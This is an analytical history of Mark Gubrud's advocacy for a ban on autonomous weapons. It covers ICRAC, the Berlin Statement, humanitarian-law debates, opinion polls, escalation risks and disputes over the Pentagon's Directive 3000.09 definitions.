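# Mark Gubrud's campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons

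## Who is Mark Gubrud, and how did he join the campaign against autonomous weapons?

Mark Gubrud is an American physicist who, by his own account, has argued since the late 1980s that no machine should decide to kill a person. He has made the case mostly in essays, blog posts and working papers, much of it through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small association of scholars. In April 2015 he read ICRAC's opening statement at United Nations talks in Geneva. ICRAC helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. ICRAC is separate from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which takes part in the same talks.

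An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. This is close to the wording of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy of November 2012. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* quotes the directive as describing weapons that "can seek, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator". The armed drones the United States has used since 2001 mostly fall outside the definition, because a person at a distant console decides when to fire and at what. The same aircraft would be an autonomous weapon if software made that decision.

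US policy has a second category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which may do other things by itself but is meant to attack only targets that a human operator has selected. Gubrud has long disagreed with the Pentagon about where to draw the line between the two categories. Gubrud (2015) also pointed out that "lethal autonomous weapons systems" still had no official definition when 118 countries met in Geneva in April 2015 to discuss them.

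### From physics to arms control

Gubrud completed his doctorate in experimental physics at the University of Maryland in 2010, working at ultra-low temperatures and on the nanometre scale. He then taught physics as an adjunct professor at the University of North Carolina. By 2013 he was a postdoctoral researcher in Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, where, according to ASU College of Law (2013), he worked on robotic and space weapons. By 2016 he was back at North Carolina as an adjunct in its Curriculum in Peace, War and Defense.

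Gubrud was writing about weapons long before he earned his doctorate. In a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he used the term "artificial general intelligence" for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace people in almost any industrial or military task.

He dates his interest in autonomous weapons to 1988, nine years before that paper. In *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2016 guest essay for IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that the idea came from the mistaken shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 by a US warship's air defence system. He conceded that human error appeared to have played the deciding part, but he also blamed the crew's heavy reliance on complex automated systems, under time pressure and with uncertain warnings of an attack. He called this the classic pattern for an accidental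 war. The incident is a slightly awkward basis for his campaign, since people made the decision to fire, and a rule requiring a human decision would not have saved the aircraft. It left him worried about speed and complexity, and about what happens to human judgment when people have to keep up with machines.

At the time, Gubrud was an intern at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington. He was studying nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules, and feared that it would set off a runaway arms race. His job included coming up with proposals for nanotechnology arms control. He saw little sense in banning "teeny-tiny Kalashnikovs", meaning smaller versions of existing weapons, and thought arms controllers should focus instead on what new technology would make possible for the first time. "One of my first ideas was a ban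 on autonomous kill decision by machines," he wrote. He thought most people would already agree that killer robots were a bad idea, so such a ban might hold.

The proposal made no progress. People "would mostly stare", and military people angrily denied that anyone would even consider letting a machine decide when to shoot. They had some grounds for this because, as Gubrud himself notes, the US military resisted autonomous weapons for years, out of concern about their legality, their controllability and the risk of hitting its own side. It cancelled or phased out two systems that came close to being autonomous weapons: the CAPTOR mine, which launched a homing torpedo at a passing submarine, and LOCAAS, a small cruise missile that would have circled over a battlefield looking for tanks or people to attack.

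Gubrud recalled all of this 28 years after the event, and the 1997 paper supports only part of it. In the paper he does discuss nanotechnology and automated war. He imagines guns that "fire themselves when an enemy is detected", and a military machine that a government could order into action "without delay or resistance". But his arms control proposals were a treaty against weapons in orbit, the completion of nuclear disarmament and the opening of states' territory to monitoring. They did not include a ban on autonomous weapons. The stares may have discouraged him, or he may have thought orbital weapons more urgent. Either way, the idea of a ban does not seem to have been central to his work throughout those three decades.

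The earliest published call for a ban that Gubrud cites is a 2004 article on the military uses of nanotechnology, which he wrote with Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technische Universität Dortmund. "Autonomous 'killer robots' should be prohibited," they wrote, and they wanted a person to make every decision to attack a target. By then the United States had been using armed drones for about three years, which Gubrud says made the question of what would come next more pressing. Five years after the article came out, Altmann helped found the first organisation devoted to the subject.

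### ICRAC and the Berlin Statement

Altmann founded ICRAC in Sheffield in September 2009 with Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow. Gubrud was not among them. A New Scientist report excerpted by ICRAC described the four founders as a robotics expert, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) is short and rather cautious. It calls for an urgent international discussion about arms control for military robots, which "should consider" the danger that such robots would make it easier to start a war, limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, and bans on robotic space weapons and on putting nuclear weapons aboard unmanned systems. It also lists a prohibition of armed autonomous systems, with the comment that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

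A year later ICRAC held its first conference, an experts' workshop in Berlin. AI researchers, arms control specialists, human rights advocates and government officials took part, according to a New York Times passage that ICRAC reproduces. The workshop probably took place in September 2010, because Moral Machines' *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), a blog post of 25 September, says it happened "this past week". ICRAC says participants endorsed the resulting text, known as the Berlin Statement, in October.

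In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, Gubrud (2012) recalled presenting the first version of that text two years earlier. He wrote that he had urged the workshop to treat the dictum "machines shall not decide to kill" as the "kernel" of a convention on robotic weapons, from which ICRAC's wider aims would follow. He said he called his proposal the "Principle of Human Control" and wanted ICRAC to declare it as a new principle, because he did not think the existing laws of war contained it. The essay appeared on ICRAC's website as a personal view that the committee had not endorsed.

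The workshop adopted something close to this. The Berlin Statement calls it "unacceptable for machines to control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force in conflict or war. It adds that where someone must make such a decision, at least one person has to be personally responsible and legally accountable for it and its foreseeable consequences. Gubrud drew attention to the change of verb between 2009, when the founders proposed that a discussion should consider a prohibition, and 2010, when the signatories said what they believed.

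The content changed too. The Mission Statement speaks of the decision to kill people. A note to the Berlin Statement extends the principle to four kinds of decision:

- to kill a human being or use lethal force against one;
- to use force that injures or incapacitates a human being;
- to begin combat between military units;
- to begin a war, whether against a state or an armed group.

On this reading, a robot that stuns people is as objectionable in principle as one that shoots them. So is a robot that starts a battle on its own, even if its first target is another machine. The rule about a responsible person is also new, since the Mission Statement does not mention accountability.

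The Berlin Statement proposes an arms control regime that would make it illegal to develop, acquire, deploy or use armed autonomous robots. Remotely controlled weapons would stay legal, but the regime would limit their range, payload and endurance, and how many of each class a state could field. It would also restrict armed robots below a minimum size.

The later text is less strict on a couple of points. The founders had wanted to discuss a ban on arming any unmanned system with nuclear weapons, while the Berlin Statement would forbid this only for "new kinds" of system, perhaps because a ballistic missile is literally an unmanned system. The note also allows for exceptions. States might keep automation where its use in weapons and security systems "has long been customary", or where there is a compelling case that people need it to protect human life from an immediate threat. The note leaves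 the exact definitions to treaty negotiators.

It is much less flexible about military necessity. The signatories want the world to "categorically reject" the claim that robots must be able to decide on their own to use force in self-defense or to beat their opponents. If the principle makes armed robots less effective, particularly against each other, the signatories welcome that as a form of arms control.

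A majority of the participants in Berlin voted for the text, but ICRAC records disagreement about its details and about the underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy. Some people could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. Twenty-one participants endorsed the text by name, including ICRAC's four founders and Gubrud, who listed his affiliation as the University of Maryland.

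It is hard to establish how much of the wording is Gubrud's. The statement does not identify a drafter, and it does not contain the phrase "Principle of Human Control". Only Gubrud has claimed that he wrote or presented the first version, in 2012 and more briefly in 2016. Still, he made the claim on ICRAC's website, where others who had been in the room could read it. The note's closing lines, about the fear of losing human control over war to "an armed, autonomous technology", also sound much like the essays he signed later. It seems fair to credit him with proposing the central idea and the workshop with the finished text.

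### The Campaign and the Geneva talks

ICRAC had expertise and a declaration but little influence with governments. That began to change in 2012, when Human Rights Watch started organising a coalition around the issue. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, launched in April 2013 with ICRAC as a founding member. By 2016, according to Gubrud's essay in IEEE Spectrum, the campaign had more than 60 member organisations.

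The Campaign took its demand to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states restrict or ban particular kinds of arms. In November 2013 the member states agreed to begin discussing autonomous weapons, a decision that ICRAC welcomed as historic. They held meetings of experts in Geneva in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. The third meeting recommended a more formal Group of Governmental Experts. ICRAC offers technical and legal expertise to the delegations and argues for a ban alongside the rest of the coalition, but the governments decide whether there will be a treaty.

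Gubrud contributed writing and analysis. In 2013 he gave a talk on what a treaty might look like and how states could check compliance with it. In his abstract in *Stopping Killer Robots*, he called autonomous weapons the "most salient and profound issue" in military robotics. His listed posts on ICRAC's site date from September 2013 to April 2015. In one he criticised the new Pentagon policy in detail. In others he responded to a commentator who had argued that autonomy would protect weapons from hackers, and concluded that Russia was not leading the world towards autonomous weapons. He also worked with Altmann on a paper about how to verify a ban.

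His formal standing in ICRAC is not entirely clear. Both biographical notes for the 2013 talk describe him as a member. When he addressed the Geneva meeting on 13 April 2015, he spoke on the committee's behalf and said "we" throughout, but the page that carries his speech, *ICRAC opening statement to the 2015 UN CCW Expert Meeting* (Gubrud, 2015), introduced him as an "ICRAC guest". There is no public explanation of the change. He may have resigned or let his membership lapse, or "guest" may have meant something narrower, such as his place on that week's delegation.

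Later evidence suggests that Gubrud was outside ICRAC. His name is missing from an undated membership list that ICRAC published while Sharkey was chair, and from a newer one, with Asaro as chair, that also includes officers, advisers and deceased members. There is no sign that he ever held office in ICRAC or in the Campaign. The author's note under his 2016 essay mentions his university post, doctorate, engineering experience and banjo-playing, but no connection with ICRAC.

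## Why did he want a ban, and why not rest it on the laws of war?

Gubrud published *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* on 19 November 2012, the same day Human Rights Watch released *Losing Humanity*. Both texts supported a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which wrote its report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued mainly that such weapons would break international humanitarian law, the rules that govern how armies fight. Gubrud thought this was a weak basis for a ban. He spent nearly half of his essay criticizing the legal argument, often with points that a defender of the weapons could have used, and then proposed new principles to replace it. He called the essay "constructively provocative".

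### What he conceded

The legal case against autonomous weapons is based mostly on two duties. Attackers must tell civilians from combatants (distinction), and they must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military advantage (proportionality). A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish "at all times", and critics of autonomous weapons say that machines cannot. In his essay on ICRAC's website, Gubrud answered that people cannot always do it either, because smoke and shadows can hide who someone is and soldiers under fire have to judge quickly. He saw no obvious reason why the law should require perfection from machines if it allows for human limits. In some circumstances, a machine might even do better than a person.

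He also asked who must distinguish combatants from civilians. The laws of war give this duty to the "parties" to a conflict, which are normally states. A state, or a commander acting for it, could send an autonomous weapon only against combatants, knowing that it will sometimes misidentify a target. Commanders already take a similar risk when they order troops to attack, because troops may misread the scene or use too much force. Gubrud concluded that the law could not reasonably forbid a responsible commander from taking some risk of error. The debate would then be about how good the machines were and how much risk was acceptable.

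Proportionality looks harder for a machine, since it means weighing lives against military gains. But Gubrud doubted that commanders have much of an objective basis for deciding what counts as excessive, beyond past examples and court rulings, which programmers could put in a database. In practice, the chance of a later review restrains commanders, and people could review a machine's decisions too. This seems the weakest of his concessions. Review would not restrain a machine as it does commanders, because a machine does not care what happens to it afterwards.

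Gubrud's most concrete case is a building where civilians may be present. An army could drop a 500-lb bomb on the roof, or it could send in a robot that recognises a particular person or anyone carrying a weapon. Gubrud accepted that the robot would probably do less harm, even if it made mistakes. The comparison changes if the army has a remotely controlled robot, but he did not think this would always be practical, because communication links fail and a very small robot may lack the bandwidth to send its operator a clear picture. He wrote that campaigners would need another principle to rule out autonomous weapons even when remote control is impractical.

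Gubrud also cited the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts weapons that contain fewer than ten submunitions, provided each one weighs more than four kilograms, picks out a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. States accepted these weapons because they endanger civilians less than masses of unreliable bomblets do. Gubrud observed that, by the same logic, it would be hard to object to a later model that made even finer decisions about when to fire, although it might well count as autonomous.

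On his reading, then, humanitarian law leads to regulation rather than a ban. If killer robots are objectionable because they are bad at recognising civilians, the remedy is to improve them, introduce them slowly and use them only in well-understood situations. This is a good argument, because an objection to poor performance supports a permanent ban only if the performance will always be poor.

### The principles he wanted to declare

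Gubrud did not think poor target recognition was the public's main worry about autonomous weapons, or his own. In his account, people start conflicts and then struggle to control them, and until now conflicts have ended when people decided to stop, for example because somebody felt the losses and said "Enough". He did not claim that people are wise about war, but he feared that machines would carry on fighting, following programs that contained military doctrine and nothing about what the war was for. He suspected that designers would leave this out on purpose because they would not want to program a fighting machine with any hint that its own side might back down.

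Where he had offered the Berlin workshop a single principle, he now proposed five that overlap:

- Human control: a person must make any decision to start using violent force, even when the target is another machine.
- Human responsibility: at least one person, and preferably exactly one, must answer for each decision to use force against a particular target at a particular time and place.
- Human dignity: people have a right not to suffer death, pain or threats on the decision of a machine, and not to live under machines that may use force to coerce them.
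- Human sovereignty: humanity must remain in charge, and handing the process of conflict over to technology could end that.
- Humanity in conflict: conflict must stay between people, who may use force only after they have failed to settle the matter peacefully.

He called the whole set of principles the Principle of Humanity in Conflict, "unless you have a better name". Parts of it apply well beyond war. The principle of dignity, for instance, would cover an armed police robot or a prison that machines ran by force.

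The principle of responsibility is the hardest to reconcile with his concessions. He had allowed that a commander might lawfully accept a known risk of machine error, but he now wrote that no commander can take responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does in circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate, even if its use is limited to a certain area or period. He called such acceptance "a mere pretense of responsibility". The two positions can be reconciled, because the concession concerned existing law and he meant the principle to add to it. He did not explain why the same commander can answer for troops, who also do unforeseeable things, though the reason may be that a soldier can stand trial.

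### What Human Rights Watch gained from the law

Human Rights Watch made the legal argument that Gubrud doubted, and illustrated it with three examples. In the first, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise that she is afraid and that the children are playing, while a robot might detect one person running towards it and two others with weapons. In the second, an aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city and is weighing the leader's importance against the civilians nearby when a school bus drives into view. In the third, a robot sentry shoots an intruder, cannot determine whether the person on the ground is still a threat, and shoots again.

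Human Rights Watch also went beyond legal arguments in its report. It argued that robots would lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing, and that leaders would go to war more readily if their own troops were safe. It also saw nobody who could fairly be blamed for a robot's crimes, since the commander might not have foreseen them and the programmer might not have intended them. Poor or displaced victims could hardly sue a manufacturer in a foreign court, and punishing the robot would achieve nothing.

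Campaigners who rely on the laws of war can ask states to apply rules they have already accepted and claim to respect, and diplomats and military lawyers know how to discuss those rules. Human Rights Watch could also press states to start legal reviews of new weapons at once, without waiting for a treaty. The risk is that the legal argument depends on what machines cannot do. Human Rights Watch wrote that understanding the intentions behind a person's actions was "something a robot could not do", and quoted a description of human-level AI as "highly desirable, but still unattainable". Those claims were easier to make in 2012 than they would be now. Its fallback was that even a robot with human-like intelligence would lack emotion and compassion, but that argument is largely about who ought to decide, which is where Gubrud began.

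A declared principle still holds when sensors improve, but it seems to bind only those who already share the intuition behind it. Gubrud replied in IEEE Spectrum that people should stop "endlessly debating" whether their horror of killer robots is valid and treat it as a "saving grace". This more or less grants the objection as a matter of philosophy, but it works better as politics, because states can agree to a treaty without anyone first proving its premise. They must still agree, and Gubrud acknowledged in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2014 that the major powers would not seriously consider a ban without substantial pressure from civil society.

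Others have tried to supply the missing argument. *Robots and Respect*, an ethics article whose acknowledgements include Gubrud, defends the intuition that something is wrong with letting machines choose targets, but grants that the case for allowing this in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. ICRAC was still making the ethical case in May 2025, when Peter Asaro delivered a statement on it at an informal UN General Assembly meeting (ICRAC, 2025).

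Gubrud and Human Rights Watch soon moved closer together. In 2012 he had stressed that campaigners could not derive their opposition from the law of war, although he had always thought the two consistent. He later wrote in the Bulletin that demands for human control, responsibility, dignity and sovereignty "fit naturally into the traditional law of war". Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) pointed out that humanitarian law deals mainly with how armies use weapons, while a treaty could also ban developing and producing them, helping to avert an arms race.

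### Does the public share the intuition?

The Martens Clause, from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, gives public feeling some legal weight. It covers cases that no treaty addresses, and it appeals to "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch cited the clause in 2012. Gubrud echoes it in his Bulletin article, where he urges opponents to say that autonomous weapons offend against both those principles and the public conscience. It therefore matters whether people really feel the repugnance that he had called "almost universal".

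Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, conducted an early test of public opinion, reported in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013). She used the polling firm YouGov to question 1,000 Americans between 10 and 12 May 2013, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. Respondents were told that people control drones remotely, but that several nations were developing weapons that could make "targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop", and were then asked how they felt about the trend towards using completely autonomous weapons in war. Of the respondents, 39% were strongly opposed, 16% somewhat opposed, 16% somewhat in favour, 10% strongly in favour and 18% not sure. Opponents thus outnumbered supporters by 55% to 26%, the two-to-one ratio that Gubrud later quoted. In a further question, 53% supported the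 campaign for a treaty and 19% opposed it.

Carpenter asked some people about "lethal robots" and others about "robotic weapons", and found no significant difference. She reported in a Duck of Minerva blog post, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), that opposition was highest among active-duty troops, though a sample of 1,000 cannot have included many of them. Gubrud emphasized the military result. Overall, a clear majority opposed the weapons, but opposition was far from almost universal.

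Michael Horowitz challenged the finding in 2016. According to Carpenter's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Horowitz asked a similar question without added context and found 48% opposed and 38% in favour. He then asked other respondents to assume that the weapons would protect US troops and work better than the alternatives, and reported less opposition. Carpenter objected that he had tested only the advantages and had not asked anyone to imagine the robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. She was right that this is a one-sided way to measure conscience. But governments that want the weapons will also talk about protecting troops, so Horowitz's result is still a problem for a campaign that relies on repugnance.

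Later surveys had results similar to Carpenter's. In December 2020, the polling company Ipsos questioned nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that 62% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 21% supported it and 17% were not sure. Amnesty International reported that an Ipsos survey in December 2018 found 52% opposed in the United States, which is close to the 2013 figure, as well as 59% in Russia and 60% in China. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned both surveys, and the later one is now six years old.

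### Would robots kill fewer civilians?

The best-known moral argument for autonomous weapons also appeals to civilian lives. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He points out that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. His proposed "ethical governor" is software that would first block any attack that broke a legal constraint or that no order required. It would then compare the expected harm to civilians with the military value of the target before allowing the robot to fire.

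Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the US warship crew that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Gubrud blamed the crew's reliance on automation, and both explanations could be right.

His claims are more modest than his critics sometimes suggest. He had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he expected robots to outperform soldiers in narrow situations, but "not soon and not easily". He thought a ban was premature but supported a moratorium. But he thought there might be a moral duty to use robots if they ever protected civilians better than soldiers did.

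Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, asked in *Autonomous Weapons at Chatham House* (2014) whether supporters of a ban would keep it even if machines came to follow humanitarian law better than people. If so, he wrote, they were willing to accept more deaths for the sake of a principle. Gubrud replied in the comments that this was not their intention, and that a world in which robot armies confronted each other would almost certainly be deadlier than one that had agreed to prevent it. He added that robots make it easier to attack opponents who lack them. People liked to compare drone strikes with carpet bombing, he wrote, but he asked whether the United States would have carpet-bombed Pakistan if it had no drones.

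This argument holds up well against Arkin. The number of civilians who die depends on how often countries fight as well as how carefully they do it, and a more discriminating weapon could still kill more people if it led to more attacks. In IEEE Spectrum, Gubrud added that remotely controlled weapons could often do the same job. He thought it was impossible to settle which policy would kill fewer people, all else being equal, and argued that all else would not be equal. He did not answer Blanchard's hypothetical, but denied that the choice it posed would arise. If people have a right not to die by a machine's decision, that right should hold even where machines would save lives, and Blanchard recalled that several speakers at Chatham House had openly said so.

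### Arms races and accidental war

By 2016 Gubrud's main reason for a ban was security. Supporters of autonomous weapons said that the weapons would revolutionise war and that no country could let its enemies have them first. If that is true, every country has to hurry. In the Bulletin, Gubrud described such claims as recycled from the Cold War. The countries pursuing the technology hardest also have nuclear weapons. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said the military would use AI to assist people, not to replace them. But he worried that adversaries might field fully autonomous weapons, and thought the United States might then have to "delegate authority to machines" because people are too slow. Gubrud hoped a ban could interrupt this race.

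Whether there is an arms race depends partly on definitions. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) accepts that countries are competing over military AI but denies that this meets the traditional definition. It still supports much of Gubrud's concern, warning that countries that believe they are in a race may skimp on testing and field unsafe systems. The article is too old to settle what happened in 2025 and 2026. To prove Gubrud right, the evidence would have to show that the major powers built autonomous weapons because their rivals were doing so, and dropped safeguards they would otherwise have kept. New weapons and bigger budgets in those years would not be enough. Gubrud had one early example of a country reacting to a rival. In 2013 Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, called for weapons that "strike on their own" and pointed to American developments.

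The argument about accidents has firmer support. Rival teams design their systems in secret, so nobody can test how two opposing networks will interact. One system might react to the other in a way neither side intended, and the fighting could spread before anyone understood what had happened. Gubrud wrote that in several Cold War crises, one or a few people decided not to escalate, whereas machines simply execute their programs. He considered a conventional war between nuclear powers risky enough, without assuming that anyone would let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

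People in defence have had similar fears. Defense One (2015) compared the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and raised the possibility of a "flash war". CNAS (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that Chinese and American scholars expected AI to speed up combat beyond human control. Competitive pressure might then lead countries to hand decisions to AI, and they might find it hard to end the war.

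Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, explained the problem in most detail in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He measured a weapon's danger by how much damage it can do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it. If a person has to approve each attack, that person can stop the weapon after the first sign of trouble. An autonomous weapon might go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same flaw might do so at the same time. Better testing would reduce the risk, but a complex system can interact with its surroundings in too many ways for anyone to check them all. Scharre advised militaries to weigh this risk against the weapons' usefulness, and to combine people and machines wherever possible.

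According to Gubrud's essay in IEEE Spectrum, Scharre also suggested that countries could negotiate "rules of the road" for autonomous systems and keep people in their battle networks as fail-safes. Gubrud thought it would be hard for people to stay calm when their machines reported an attack, and that the weapons might already be fighting by the time anyone identified a false alarm. This is a serious objection if people only supervise, because the weapons keep going while they think. It is much weaker against the fail-safe in Scharre's paper, where nothing fires until someone approves. A frightened operator is also just as much of a problem for Gubrud, who wants a person to make the same decision.

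Gubrud also argued that countries unable to agree on a simple ban would be unlikely to agree on complicated rules. That does not follow, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their warships in 1972 without giving up their fleets. A ban is easier to write, but it would require the strongest militaries to give up weapons they expect to need. Gubrud's better point is about speed, since two networks of autonomous weapons could follow every rule and still react to a false alarm faster than anyone could stop them.

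## Which weapons did he want banned, and why did he dispute the Pentagon's definitions?

A treaty against autonomous weapons has to specify which weapons it covers. The United States was the first country to publish a policy that made such a distinction. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the policy, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban. Over the next three years, Gubrud repeatedly argued that the Pentagon's distinction would break down. He also disagreed with some of his allies about how to interpret the directive.

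### What the directive allows

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets by itself, even if a person is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets an operator has selected, but it may still find, track and identify possible targets by itself, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target.

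The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which find their targets after launch. They qualify if their users follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in the sensor's view when it switches on.

A lot depends on what it means to select a target, but the directive defines target selection only as the decision to attack a particular target or group of targets. It does not explain how specific an operator has to be. Gubrud wondered whether a name would be enough, or a type, a location or a kind of behaviour, and whether the answers would become more permissive as the technology improved.

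The definitions also use different tests, since a weapon is autonomous because of what it can do but semi-autonomous because of what someone intends it to do. A weapon that can choose its own targets, but whose owners intend to use it only against targets they have selected, would seem to fit both definitions.

A weapon's classification determines who has to approve it. Semi-autonomous weapons can use any kind of force against any target, including people, and go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval procedures. So do supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. The same is true of autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

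Any other autonomous weapon needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before the military fields it. (Gubrud at first counted three under secretaries.) In cases of "urgent military operational need", the three officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive all of the review's requirements except the legal one.

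### A moratorium or a green light?

Gubrud's first reaction was mixed. Six days after Carter signed the directive, Gubrud (2012) wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that it looked like "a stony rejection" of the call for a ban, but that on closer examination "a more complicated picture emerges". He approved of counting supervised weapons as autonomous. As he understood it, the policy let machines target other machines but left the targeting of men to men, which suggested "some level of sensitivity" to the prospect of robots attacking people.

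Human Rights Watch had argued that robots could not obey the laws of war, and Gubrud also suspected that the directive had a tactical purpose in giving that duty to the commanders and operators who used them. Charli Carpenter, who later conducted the 2013 opinion poll, was more hopeful. She argued at Duck of Minerva that the directive's legal reviews would force the Pentagon to address the campaigners' case, because people could not limit the effects of a weapon they could not override. Gubrud replied in the comments that the Pentagon would just deny this, promise to use such weapons only where commanders judged the risk to civilians acceptable, and talk about naval combat and drones fighting drones.

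In April 2013, Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* called the directive "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons", subject to certain waivers. Human Rights Watch reasoned that the default rule limited such weapons to non-lethal force for up to ten years, and it treated approval by the three officials as a waiver of that rule. But it also called the provision for urgent need a "loophole within this loophole" and pointed out that the policy did not bind the CIA.

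Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy*, a page on the coalition's website, still used the word "moratorium" and immediately afterwards quoted Gubrud's remark about sensitivity, as if he agreed. The page also claimed that the policy required a human to always be "in-the-loop". That phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

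Gubrud disputed that the Pentagon's policy was a moratorium, an idea he called a "myth" in a comment in The New Atlantis. In September 2013 he published *US killer robot policy*, which is on ICRAC's website with the subtitle "Full speed ahead". A Defense Department spokesman had confirmed to him that a ten-year expiry date was routine for directives and that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything".

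In 2012 Gubrud had concentrated on the directive's restrictions on weapons that attack people by themselves. Ten months later the directive had not changed, but he was more worried about semi-autonomous weapons, which needed no special approval. He called the boundary between the two categories "fuzzy and broken". He argued that a weapon that finds and ranks targets, then waits for an operator's OK, would need at most "a trivial modification", perhaps a hack, to attack without it. He wrote that at least three companies were already selling such systems.

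He did not mention that the directive requires designers to make sure a semi-autonomous weapon aboard a drone does not start choosing new targets when it loses contact with its operator. This safeguard protects against accidents, but it would not stop a military that wanted to make the modification.

Gubrud also saw the directive as a way around the military's reluctance. He cited Navy scientist John Canning's account of a 2003 meeting where Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected to autonomous weapons and did not think they could ever approve them. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, in a report Carter had commissioned, complained of "material obstacles" to the acceptance of autonomy within the department. Carter signed the directive later that year.

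Gubrud was right about the directive's text. Officials could approve a lethal autonomous weapon whenever they thought it met the criteria, and the directive did not suspend development of such weapons. It is less clear how demanding the criteria are. CSIS called the senior review "incredibly rigorous", while Gubrud thought its requirements were not much stricter than those for any other weapon.

Human Rights Watch may still have been right about the effect. It later noted that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. That would suggest a moratorium if the United States was not building autonomous weapons, but not if the Pentagon was building them and classifying them as semi-autonomous. Gubrud thought he knew of one such weapon.

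### The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile

In April 2015 Gubrud examined the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lockheed Martin was then putting the missile into production, and the US military planned to deploy it in 2018. In the company's promotional video, the missile flies around unexpected threats after launch, searches for an enemy fleet, picks out the one ship it will attack and plans a final approach to get past the ship's defences. It does this without contact with any human decision maker, though it may be exchanging information with other missiles.

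Gubrud had asked officials about the missile in December 2013, at a robotics competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, near Miami. If it was an autonomous weapon, it should have needed senior approval. The officials did not answer, but John Markoff of the New York Times later obtained confirmation that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous, presumably because of the directive's provision for fire-and-forget missiles. If a person chooses the ship before launch, the missile is only seeking a target that an operator has already selected.

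Gubrud answered by describing what happens when the missile approaches an unknown ship. Its antenna picks up radar signals and a lens focuses infrared light onto a sensor. Both signals vary with the angle of approach, and bad weather or enemy countermeasures may degrade them. The onboard computers compare the results with a database and score how well the ship matches the target. If the score is above a threshold, the missile attacks. The designers can set the threshold high, but they cannot require certainty, because then the missile would never hit anything. So the missile has to decide, on uncertain evidence, whether this is the right ship. Gubrud compared it to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows and take them for the things themselves.

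I think this describes the machine correctly, but it does not show that the human decision is meaningless. A person still decided that a certain enemy cruiser should be sunk. The missile decides whether the object in front of it is that cruiser, and if it is wrong, it may sink a cruise liner that nobody selected. People make such mistakes too, as the crew that shot down the Iranian airliner did, but under Gubrud's principles a person should make that judgment and answer for it.

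Paul Scharre, a principal author of the directive, and Michael Horowitz had been debating the matter with Gubrud. They suggested that a semi-autonomous weapon should be one intended to attack only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". They did not want to call anything the weapon did a "decision", because this might raise "murky issues of machine intelligence and free will". Gubrud found their definition little different from the old one. He wrote that even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous if a human only has to nominate the target.

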